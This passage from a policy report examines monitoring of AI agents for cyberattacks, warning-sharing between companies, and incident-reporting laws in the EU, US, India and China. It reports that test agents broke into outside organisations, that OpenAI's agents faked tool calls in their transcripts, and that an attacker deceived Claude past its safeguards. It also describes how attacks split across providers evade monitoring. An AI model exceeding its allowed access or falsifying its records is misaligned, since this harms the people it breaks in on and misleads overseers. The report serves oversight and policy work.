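Critics can argue that monitoring by providers burdens the wrong people. Honest customers pay for it, lose time to false alarms and accept that someone may read their work, while serious attackers switch to a model that nobody watches. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that developers' protections fail against attackers who control open-weight models. They add that a weaker model may be good enough, because an agent can attack thousands of targets at little cost and the attacker makes a profit even if only a few attempts succeed.

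Hugging Face's experience supports the point about honest users. When it first sent logs of the July attack to leading commercial models for analysis, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Willison recounts that Hugging Face therefore investigated with GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Because the safeguards could not distinguish a victim from an attacker, a legitimate defender had to leave the monitored services while it was investigating an attack. Providers could reduce this problem by verifying defenders in advance, as some could do for security testers.

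The claim about attackers is only partly right. GTG-1002 used a hosted model even though a state-sponsored group could presumably have run its own. Hosted models are stronger, and attackers who use them don't have to maintain a cluster of processors. Price is less of an obstacle to leaving hosted models. AISI estimates that one long attempt on its simulated network costs $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But those are prices for using the models through a company, and an attacker who rents or buys hardware may pay more.

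The attacker Unit 42 describes is an example of displacement. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that before anyone warned it, it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. The attacker relied mainly on DeepSeek, probably because it was more permissive. OpenAI's measures narrowed the attacker's choice of models but did not end the campaign. Unit 42 attributes the agent's failures to the way the targets happened to be set up, so they don't show that DeepSeek's model was too weak.

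The objection doesn't apply to agents that go beyond their tasks, because their deployers have no reason to avoid a monitor. Some companies will still choose open-weight models to save money or keep their data private. These companies can read their own agents' traces, but the quality of the monitoring will depend on the work they put into it.

### Which agents a joint scheme would reach

The premise is strongest for accidents. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agents that broke into outside organisations during tests all ran on their developers' own models, so a provider could have watched them all. The premise also holds for attackers who want the newest abilities or the convenience of a hosted model, at least until open-weight models catch up. It fails when a careful attacker uses a private model, in which case the warning has to come from a cloud company or the target.

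China's participation would matter because DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI make some of the strongest open-weight models and also sell access to them. If only American providers watched for attacks, an attacker could use a Chinese company's service, as the attacker Unit 42 described did, without having to run a model. If Chinese providers watched too, that attacker would have to find a less careful host or spend the money and effort to run the model privately.

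## Sharing warnings between companies

The seventh premise is that companies and states will share what they see. Sharing between companies matters because a company can read all its own traces and still miss an attack that runs partly elsewhere. Irregular warns that several AI companies may already have served the same state-backed operation without realising it, because each received only part of the work, and that part looked like reasonable security work.

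Suppose an attacker wants a hospital's patient files. Company A's model turns a list of the hospital's public servers into a plan for a security review. Company B's model writes a program that tries common passwords on a certain kind of file server, and the request doesn't mention the hospital. The attacker runs the program on a machine rented from company C, which sees forty connections to the hospital in one night. Each company can think of an innocent explanation. A consultant might want the plan, a student might want the program, and the connections might come from a supplier's backup.

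Combining what the three companies know could remove most false alarms. If they have the same million customers and each wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them a day, each has 1,000 false alarms a day. If their mistakes are unrelated, A and B will both flag the same harmless customer about once a day, and all three will do so about once in three years. But honest security testers look suspicious to all three companies, so if 200 of the customers are testers, all three may flag the same 200 people every day.

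The companies would also have to work out that the three accounts belong to one attacker, who has probably used three names. The hospital's address appears in A's and C's records but not in B's. Whether anyone can link the accounts depends on what the companies show each other.

### From counts to full traces

| What a company shares | Hospital example | What the receiver could detect | What it reveals |
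|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | Password attacks on file servers rose from 3 to 40 this week | A trend, but no particular attacker | Almost nothing about customers |
| Technical indicators | The rented machine's address; a hash of the program | The same machine or program in its own records | Little, unless an innocent customer used the address |
| Descriptions of behaviour | A "security review" of a hospital, followed by password testing in small pieces | The same method under new names and addresses | Some of the company's detection methods |
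| Account identities | Name, email address, payment card | The same person's other accounts | Who the customer is, guilty or not |
| Full traces | Instructions, outputs, tool calls and results | Missing steps, other targets, signs of intent | The customer's data, the victim's data and how the model works |

Counts would do more to inform the public than to stop attacks. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* argues that public knowledge of AI cyberattacks depends on a few fragile sources, such as occasional reports from security companies.

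Indicators are most useful soon after an attack, before the attacker changes them. Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, and OpenAI recognised its role on 20 July. If Hugging Face had sent AI companies a list of the stolen credentials soon after the cutoff, OpenAI could have found them in its transcripts days earlier. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but OpenAI might have stopped its tests before agents broke into its own infrastructure on 19 July.

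Descriptions of behaviour stay useful for longer because changing a whole method takes an attacker more work than renting a new machine, which takes minutes, or having an agent write a new program for each target. A company that received the description in the table could add it to the written policy its monitoring model follows. The model would then check every account for that sequence, but it would also flag consultants who really were reviewing a hospital's security.

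### Matching hashed indicators

A company can let others search for an indicator without revealing it by sharing only its hash, the short code described earlier. The others hash the entries in their own records and look for a match. This works well for stolen keys and long random passwords, because recovering the original from the hash is impractical.

Hashing works badly for network addresses. The older and still common kind of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, and a good graphics card can hash them all in seconds, so anyone with the list of hashes could recover the addresses. Companies could mix a secret key into each hash to stop outsiders from doing this, but other members who hold the key could still do it. A more elaborate method, private set intersection, lets two companies find the entries their lists share without either one seeing the rest of the other's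 list.

None of these methods can match behaviour, because two descriptions of the same attack will rarely use the same words. They also fail if the attacker changes even a single character of a program. A match may also lead to an innocent customer, as with the hijacked application on Modal.

### Why companies hold back

Many of the obstacles are legal. In the United States, the main law addressing them is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" with each other or with the government. An attacker's address or method would probably qualify, but a full trace contains much that is unrelated to the threat.

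The most immediate problem is that a trace can include customers' secrets, such as unreleased program code or a law firm's strategy. Some business customers also have contracts that forbid the provider to retain their requests. The provider can still monitor each request as it passes through, and keep only the alarm and a few indicators if the contract allows it, but it can't search old requests for an indicator that another company sends a week later. When companies do share information, the Act preserves its trade-secret protection and legal privilege, according to *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie.

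Traces also contain personal data about people who never used the agent, such as the hospital's patients. A company can usually leave names out of an indicator or a description, but removing them from a full trace may also remove the evidence. The Act protects companies from liability for disclosing personal information related to a threat. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* adds that this protection depends on the company following the Act's privacy limits.

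Competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other about their customers, and an agreement to refuse the same customer can look like a boycott. The Act exempts sharing threat information from these rules, but it does not permit competitors to exchange customer lists or organise boycotts. Sharing an attacker's address should therefore be fairly safe, while a joint list of banned customers is riskier.

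A company that sends a warning also shows that it knew about a danger. If OpenAI had circulated its alarm of 27 June, a victim's lawyers could have used it to argue that OpenAI let the test continue despite the danger. The Act protects a company against claims over sharing the warning, but not against claims that it operated an agent carelessly. The Act also doesn't require companies to act on warnings, which makes joining an exchange safer but lets members ignore what they receive.

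Finally, rivals could train their own models on shared reasoning records, a practice called distillation. Some developers already make their reasoning summaries less precise to prevent this. A company could share only the tool calls and their results, but the warning would then include less evidence of intent. The risk is probably small, since distillation normally takes a large number of examples and companies would need to share records only from suspected attacks.

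Competitors have also cooperated to keep their models from being copied. According to *AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real*, a commentary based on Bloomberg's reporting, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced in April 2026 that they were sharing detection methods to stop Chinese companies from distilling their models. Rivals can evidently share sensitive information when they all stand to lose. But they shared it through a body that it would now be awkward to invite Chinese companies to join.

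### The Frontier Model Forum

That body is the Frontier Model Forum, which Meserole (2026), its executive director, described to Congress as an industry-supported non-profit. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, set out in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026):

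- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards)
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them
- dangerous capabilities, including the ability to carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously

Members may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving systems that detect misuse, preparing for incidents and profiling attackers. These limits are meant to protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within competition law.

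The agreement fits some warnings about agents better than others. If GTG-1002's method of deceiving Claude also worked on other models, members could share information about it as a weakness. But the agreement's definition of a threat covers attacks on AI models, not attacks by agents on hospitals. A warning about an agent that broke into a hospital without being tricked might fit only under dangerous capabilities, a category that seems better suited to general findings than to a machine's address.

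Members of the Frontier Model Forum have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and safety methods, according to its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum credits this sharing with concrete improvements at member companies, but it doesn't say how many warnings members shared or how many attacks, if any, those warnings stopped. It also treats sharing as preparation for future risks. Under its scheme, the real-time work happens during incident response, which the affected company mainly leads. Hugging Face is not a member, so even a fast exchange inside the Forum would not have reached it directly.

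The Forum plans to try voluntary sharing with other AI companies and is exploring how to share with governments. It cautions against making a voluntary warning automatically trigger a legal duty to report, because companies would then share less. This concern is fair, but keeping voluntary warnings separate from mandatory reports could also let a company disclose a serious incident only through the voluntary channel, where the public and regulators may never hear of it.

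### Older bodies and an expiring law

Other industries have shared warnings about hackers for much longer. Since the late 1990s, American banks, power companies and others have set up information sharing and analysis centres, one for each sector. Members send the centre indicators and descriptions of attacks, and it passes them on, often without naming the victim. A hospital that noticed the forty connections could warn other hospitals this way. Sharing works less well between hospitals and the AI companies, which hold the traces but may not belong to the hospital's centre.

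The US government launched a newer clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026. Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, that industry and government engineers use it to check reports of software flaws, rank them and fix the flaws. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* emphasises that participation is voluntary. Gold Eagle collects information about flaws, not about agents' activity, but if a provider sees agents trying to exploit a particular flaw, engineers can repair that one first. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised federal officials advance access to its threat intelligence. At the launch, the administration had not specified who would run Gold Eagle from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

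Both the sector centres and Gold Eagle rely on the 2015 Act, which Congress keeps renewing for only a few months at a time. The Act lapsed at the end of September 2025. Congress revived it in November, let it lapse again for a few days around the start of February 2026, and then extended it to 30 September. A further extension runs to 11 December. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reported on 23 November that the Act was still due to expire then.

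The House of Representatives' annual defence bill would extend the Act for longer, through 2035, and require the government to be able to share indicators in real time, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Thirty-five business associations support this. But a Senate vote to open debate on its own version failed in July, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain after the November elections. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies the main obstacle to a lasting deal as Senator Rand Paul, who wants the renewal to address concerns about free speech.

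Companies could still share information during a lapse, but new exchanges would lose the Act's protection. This probably matters more to a cautious company's lawyers than to its engineers, and the lawyers may decide whether a warning goes out. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the Act with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telephone networks. That response included sharing information with 80 other countries. Wiley Rein is a law firm that advises companies that benefit from the Act, and its example doesn't show how much those companies would have shared without it.

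### Evaluators inside the laboratories

A company unwilling to show its traces to competitors may show them to a few outsiders it trusts. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. It explained that some safety information is commercially sensitive or would help attackers, so evaluators can examine it and publish their conclusions instead.

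The team's six members received company laptops and office space, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relies on TechCrunch. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports. It can ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's design, but METR may say publicly what kind of material it removed and whether it agreed with the removal. Other evaluators work on stricter terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

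On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's September promise to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz thinks they may still satisfy the weaker commitment to outside auditors that both companies made at the White House later in September.

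Critics have also questioned whether the evaluators are independent and numerous enough. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture to evaluate it while the two run a joint business group. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory, and that large banks get teams of resident examiners.

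These evaluators could check whether a company's monitoring works and whether the company acts on alarms, which outsiders couldn't do after the Hugging Face attack. They are much less suited to catching the hospital's attacker, because their job is to assess risks rather than answer alarms at night. METR might be able to recognise the same attack method at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but only if its agreements let it use what it learns at one company when working with the other.

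### Proposals for reporting to government

Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, want the US government to investigate attacks that companies can't explain on their own. In Lawfare, they propose an AI Security Review Board with full-time experts, its own budget and the power to demand evidence. They model it on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated a Chinese break-in at Microsoft in 2023 and blamed a series of avoidable errors. Microsoft said it was adopting all 16 of that board's recommendations. The earlier board had only part-time members and could not compel anyone to testify, and the Trump administration dissolved it in early 2025.

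Such a board could combine the evidence held by companies A, B and C because it could demand their records. It would do so months after the attack, too late for the hospital that was attacked, but its findings would help the next one. Egan and Nie pair the board with a long-term renewal of the 2015 Act, which would provide faster warnings. However, companies might share less freely if a board could later demand the rest of the evidence. National laws that already require incident reports raise a similar difficulty.

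A proposal in Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* covers a much smaller group of agents. In August 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered a programme in which private companies would hack foreign criminal groups under US government control. The article proposes that any AI agents these companies use be monitored in real time, with tamper-proof logs and a way to shut them down. Congressional committees would also receive a report whenever an operation exceeded its limits. The proposal doesn't cover ordinary commercial agents, but it includes some that a government would be especially reluctant to let anyone else monitor.

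### The surveillance objection

A system that reads agents' traces for signs of an attack could also search them for anything else. People ask agents about illnesses, legal disputes and political campaigns. If companies or governments pooled the traces, they would have a means of mass surveillance, even if they had pooled them only to detect attacks.

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a useful comparison, although it concerns communications in general and not AI agents. It allows agencies to collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* explains that the agencies also pick up information about Americans and can search it later. In a letter quoted in Macon's *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (2026), 27 civil-liberties and other groups allege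 that officials have abused Section 702 to spy on protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a political campaign. Section 702 expired in June 2026, but existing court orders let agencies continue collecting until March 2027.

The privacy objection is strongest against a central store of full traces. It is much weaker if each company reads only its own traces, as several already do, and shares indicators of suspected attacks. The companies' own monitoring still affects privacy, but sharing these indicators adds little to that effect.

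Legal limits on use can help too, though they tend to have exceptions. The 2015 Act mostly restricts federal agencies to using shared information for cybersecurity, but also lets them use it against certain other crimes, including identity theft and espionage. A stricter law could require a court order before anyone requests an account holder's identity, and a permanent record of every search. The House's proposed renewal of Section 702 includes similar safeguards, such as monthly reviews of the FBI's searches for Americans' information.

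Hashed indicators hide innocent customers' data from other companies, but they also hide what the sender is looking for. A company that receives a list of hashes from a government can't easily tell whether a given hash represents an attack program or a banned pamphlet. Someone independent would have to check the originals before the list goes out.

### How far companies are likely to share

For companies, the premise is most plausible when the warning is narrow and the sender has nothing to hide. American AI companies already share jailbreaks with each other, and adding indicators of a directed attack would be a small step. These indicators would often be enough to find the same attacker elsewhere, even if nobody shared a full trace. An attack split up as carefully as the one on the hospital would probably still get through, because B's record contains nothing that A could match, not even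 the hospital's address.

After an accident, by contrast, the evidence is often in one company's records, so the company doesn't need to consult its rivals, but it does have to admit to the victim what its agent did. In the Medicare case, that notice came a month after the discovery. A provider could shorten such a delay with a staffed contact point and a rule to notify victims within hours. This wouldn't require a shared database and would reveal little about anyone except the company responsible.

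## What national rules require

A company that waits a month to tell a victim what its agent did may be breaking the law in one country but not in another. Four separate duties matter for monitoring: keeping logs, watching them live, reporting incidents and stopping the agent. The rules also differ in force, because an authority can penalise a company for breaking a law but not for ignoring guidance, and a promise binds only the companies that made it.

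| Jurisdiction | Keep logs | Watch live | Report incidents | Stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Law for high-risk systems from December 2027: at least six months | Law for high-risk systems from December 2027, but with no required speed | Law for the most capable models now; the deadlines are a promise | Law for high-risk systems from December 2027: a person must be able to interrupt them |
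| United States | No general federal duty | Promise of internal controls | State law, for the gravest incidents | No general federal duty |
| India | Law: 180 days | Guidance; by law, the authorities can demand near-real-time data after an incident | Law: six hours | Guidance; by law, the authorities can order action after an incident |
| China | Law: at least six months of network logs | Law for networks, not for agents' traces | Law: one to four hours for larger incidents | Law for public AI services whose users break the law |

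### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, which it defines mainly by their use. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among these uses. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Under the Act, the provider is whoever puts the system on the market. This may be the company that sells the harness rather than the one that runs the model.

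Article 12 doesn't specify most of what a log must contain. It sets a minimum only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, including a record of who checked the result. Agent frameworks often don't record who checked a result, but the Act doesn't require this of other high-risk systems.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending law known as the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved their start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Leaseurope gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside other products, such as machinery.

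Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident to national authorities within 15 days. The limit is 10 days after a death and 2 days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Omnibus probably delays this duty too, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk start later. If an agent breaks in but only reads files, the incident might not count as serious unless it violates laws that protect fundamental rights, such as data-protection law.

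Even in 2028, none of these rules would cover the health charity's agent, because compiling a table of medicine spending is not a high-risk use. Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* that the Act's drafters did not have agents in mind.

### Reports on the most capable models

A different part of the Act covers the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required them to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, "without undue delay". Companies that sign the Commission's code of practice, as OpenAI has, must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved, and a serious cybersecurity breach within five.

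On 20 July 2026, OpenAI recognised its role in the Hugging Face attack, so under the code its first report to the Commission would have been due by 25 July. Reports under the code should also include the chain of events and any pattern of near misses that the company's monitoring had detected, so a full report on the attack should mention the alarm of 27 June.

But the Act may not cover the attack. Ziegler notes in *Wer schützt Europa vor KI-Auswüchsen?* that the Act exempts research and development. The exemption ends when a company tests a system in real-world conditions, and it's unclear whether a closed test counts as real-world testing once its agents reach the internet.

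The AI Office has some power to find out what happened. It has sent companies more than 30 requests for further information, according to ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz*, and the Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue. For OpenAI, the maximum would be just under 400 million euros, based on 2025 figures. The Commission can also take a model off the European market. However, its proceedings usually take months or years, so these powers can't stop an agent during an attack.

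Ziegler also mentions the Cyber Resilience Act, which has required makers of digital products to report incidents since 11 September 2026. A company that sells agent software may have to report an attack on its product within a day. The duty concerns the product's own security, so it may not apply when a secure product breaks into someone else's computer.

### Does Europe demand live monitoring?

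t3n claims that the EU and US authorities demand real-time monitoring of agents, but does not name a law or an authority. The AI Act comes closest in Article 26, under which deployers of high-risk systems must monitor them according to the provider's instructions. Article 14 adds that a person must be able to interrupt the system, for example with a stop button. Neither article sets a time within which anyone must read a log. A deployer who reads the logs every Friday could arguably comply, if the instructions ask for no more.

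The code of practice lists monitoring a model's inputs and outputs as one possible safeguard, and signatories may choose others. In July 2026 Csernatoni and Pawlak proposed monitoring agents in real time because, they wrote, EU rules gave only limited guidance on such monitoring. The European part of t3n's claim therefore seems to present a proposal as a demand.

### American promises and state laws

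The federal government relies on a promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITWeb describes it as voluntary and as Trump's alternative to "overly burdensome regulation". A company could include live monitoring among its internal controls, but no court could enforce the accord if the company later switched the monitoring off.

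Some US states require developers to report incidents, but only a narrow set of them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it covers involve injury, death or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour reporting deadline from January 2027. Neither law requires developers to monitor agents in real time.

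The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, but it might still fall under California's law. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and OpenAI's agents faked tool calls in their own transcripts. However, the deception must indicate a materially greater risk of catastrophe and must not occur in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could argue that the agents' experiments were too small to indicate such a risk.

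State officials can also subpoena evidence after an incident, but a company can hand over only the records it kept. ITWeb reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models.

The "Five Eyes" intelligence-sharing countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued guidance on agentic AI in spring 2026. t3n may have been referring to this guidance in the part of its claim about the United States. The guidance is not legally binding, but a victim's lawyers might cite it to show what a careful operator would have done.

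### India's six hours

India has the broadest binding rules of the four. CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) apply to companies, data centres and government bodies, whether or not they use AI. An organisation must report a listed incident, such as unauthorised access to computers or an attack on an AI system, within six hours of noticing or hearing about it. Organisations must also keep logs of all their systems in India for 180 days and synchronise their clocks to an official time source, which would help investigators match one company's records with another's. Cloud companies must keep each customer's verified name, network addresses and stated purpose for five years after the customer leaves.

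When CERT-In responds to an incident, it can order an organisation to act or to supply information in a form "up to and including near real-time". This is the closest any of the four jurisdictions comes to a legal power of live monitoring. However, it covers only particular incidents, and CERT-In cannot use it until somebody notices one.

The advisory of 15 October 2026 goes much further but is guidance. According to Hindustan Times, CERT-In asks AI developers, research laboratories and testing agencies to:

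- block all outside connections by default, in the network itself and not through instructions to the model
- use fake targets and fake passwords, and state which systems the agent may touch
- log each request and watch agents as they work, because a later review "can miss activity that a model's reasoning makes appear legitimate"
- halt a test automatically when the agent reaches a system outside it, obtains credentials that belong to others, or indicates that it can't get any further
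- give an independent operator the power to end the run
- tell the victim and CERT-In promptly if an agent gets into a real system, and help with the clean-up

NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* summarises the third request as monitoring "in real time". For organisations that use agents, ETV Bharat lists a separate, short-lived identity for each run and a tamper-resistant log of every action that affects live systems or data.

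The law firm Khaitan & Co (2026) wrote that an earlier CERT-In advisory, from April, lacked the statutory force of the 2022 Directions. The October advisory presumably lacks it too.

A third document, CERT-In's 4 November guidelines for auditing AI systems, calls for continuous monitoring of the most critical systems and extends to foreign companies with Indian users. It is unclear whether the guidelines are binding. The Indian Express' *CERT-In sets six-hour reporting deadline for AI security incidents* describes them as requirements, but Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* points out that the 107-page document names no legal basis, start date or penalty. Until CERT-In supplies these, companies can reasonably treat continuous monitoring as guidance. The six-hour reporting deadline and the requirement to keep logs for 180 days are already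 binding under the 2022 Directions.

It is also uncertain whether the six-hour reporting deadline binds an AI provider whose agent breaks into an Indian company. B Ravindran of IIT Madras and Jayat Joshi of the Secure AI Futures Lab argue in The New Indian Express that the duty falls on the victim, who may never learn of the break-in, and they want to extend it to the provider. But the Directions require "any" company that notices an incident to report it, and don't limit this to incidents on its own computers. Still, the October text in CERT-In's *Advisories* calls the providers' reports "voluntary disclosures", which suggests that the agency doesn't consider providers bound. A short amendment could settle the matter.

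### China's network rules

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to monitor their networks and keep logs for at least six months. These logs would show an agent's connections but not its task. Incident-reporting rules in force since November 2025 set some of the world's shortest deadlines. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report an incident classed as "relatively major" or worse, and most other operators have four. A leak of personal data generally counts as "relatively major" only if it affects at least a million people.

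China's 2023 measures on generative AI also require a provider that discovers a user breaking the law with its service to restrict, suspend or end the service, keep the records and report to the authorities. DeepSeek would have had to take these steps against the attacker Unit 42 described if it had noticed him and the measures had covered his account. The measures apply only to services for the public in China, so they probably don't cover a company's own tests, such as the evaluation behind the Tencent Cloud fleet.

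### One break-in, four countries

Suppose an Indian software company uses an American provider's model to look for faults in a billing program, and runs the harness on a machine rented from a cloud company in Shanghai. The agent finds a German hospital's password in public code, opens the hospital's database and copies 4,000 patient records. Weeks later, at 09:00 on a Monday, the provider finds the break-in while reviewing old traces. It immediately tells the hospital and the Indian company.

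| Who reports | Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese host | Chinese incident rules, but 4,000 records are probably too few | Monday 13:00, if it learns of the incident at 09:00 |
| Indian deployer | CERT-In's Directions, if they cover an attack on someone else | Monday 15:00 |
| German hospital | EU cybersecurity law: an early warning, if the incident is significant | Tuesday 09:00 |
| German hospital | EU data-protection law (GDPR) | Thursday 09:00 |
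| American provider | EU code of practice, if the company signed it and the breach is serious | Saturday 09:00 |
| American provider | California law, but this is probably not a critical safety incident | Tuesday of the third week |

The first reports are due before anyone is likely to know what the agent copied, so they will contain little detail and may contradict each other. All the deadlines also run from when somebody notices the intrusion, so the agent may have broken in two months earlier without anyone missing a deadline. If the provider had never reviewed its traces, none of the deadlines would have started to run.

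The hospital now wants the full trace to find out whether the agent sent the records anywhere else. The provider has the instructions and outputs, but US law generally bars companies that store customers' messages from giving the contents to a foreign government without American legal process or the customer's consent. It's unsettled whether this covers an agent's trace, so a cautious provider will probably wait for the Indian company's permission.

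The Shanghai machine holds the network record. China's Data Security Law forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or police force without official approval, so a direct request from German prosecutors could take months. The Indian company may be able to download its own machine's logs sooner. CERT-In's Directions require it to keep those logs in India anyway, and China's export rules exempt most personal data that a company brought in from abroad.

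Those logs may contain the patients' records, since a harness often stores the text that a tool returns. The hospital will want every copy deleted, but the Directions require the Indian company to keep its logs for 180 days, and CERT-In could order it to hand them over. The company could probably satisfy both the hospital and the Directions by deleting the medical text but keeping the time, the command and a hash of the result, if CERT-In agrees that this still counts as the log.

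The hospital, too, faces limits when it sends evidence abroad. Computer Weekly's *Was sagt der Datenschutz zu KI-Agenten?* explains that under the GDPR, anyone who processes personal data with agents must limit what they use it for, how much they process and how long they keep it. *KI-Agenten einsetzen* adds that companies must check whether data goes to countries outside the EU and whether suitable safeguards exist there. The hospital could use an exception for legal claims, but only for the records needed for the claim.

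Governments also order companies to withhold AI models. The EU's cybersecurity agency waited months for access to some of the most important models because of a temporary American export ban, according to ZDFheute. An EU official told AFP that this could happen again.

Most of these conflicts concern the full trace. The provider's first message needs to include only the name of the database, the times of access and which password to revoke, none of which is patient data. The provider can also cut off the agent without asking any of the four governments. The Indian company could shorten the later delays by agreeing in its contract to let the provider share relevant parts of a trace with a victim.

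### Is it too early to require live monitoring?

Reporting deadlines don't make anyone notice an attack sooner, so a legislature might want to require live monitoring. One objection is that common agent frameworks leave gaps in their records, so a company could install a monitor, pass an inspection and still be unable to tell an intruder from a permitted program. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems partly because the technical standards for meeting them weren't ready. A monitoring law would need similar standards, and the main shared format for agents' traces was still unfinished in October 2026.

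Such a law would also conflict with data protection. A monitor that reads everything an office agent handles will read employees' messages and customers' complaints, nearly all of them harmless. A small company would probably buy the cheapest product that satisfied the law, and might then pay more attention to the product's alarms than to exposed passwords, which agents used to get into the Indian companies.

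But waiting may not improve the records, since companies have little incentive to pay for better ones unless the law requires it. Some of CERT-In's triggers also work with existing records. A firewall can detect a connection to a forbidden address without knowing the agent's task or who approved it, and the run can then stop automatically. The firewall's rules still have to be written carefully. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through Artifactory, so a rule that trusted all of Artifactory's connections would have missed them.

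These objections are much weaker for developers' own tests. The developer writes the task, controls the provider's and harness's records, and can keep customers' data out. There are few such developers, and their tests produced most of the accidental break-ins disclosed in 2026. Yet binding rules are weakest for these tests, since the EU exempts much research, China's measures cover services offered to the public, and India's advisory is not binding. A law could start by requiring live monitoring and automatic stops in tests of agents that can hack. For ordinary deployers, it could start by requiring records of agents' identities, permissions and human approvals.

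Even that narrower law would need inspectors who could tell whether a monitor works, not just whether it is running. Harshvardhan Pandit, an AI researcher quoted by ZDFheute, thinks the responsible department of the EU's AI Office already needs "many more people and technical expertise" for the existing rules. An inspector could test a monitor by planting a forbidden connection and timing how long the company took to stop it, which would reveal more than a written policy.

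## The United States and China

None of these national rules requires one government to warn another about an attack, so warnings between the United States and China depend on what the two governments agree. By December 2026 they had agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, but neither had published what counts as an incident, who would answer a message, or what the recipient should do in response.

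### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Four days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo spoke of developing and governing AI together and did not mention attacks.

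The two governments had held official AI talks before, in Geneva in May 2024. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, published by Tsinghua University, Sun (2026) calls that meeting a cautious but meaningful step. But in the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) note that the Geneva talks stalled, and they want both delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts this time.

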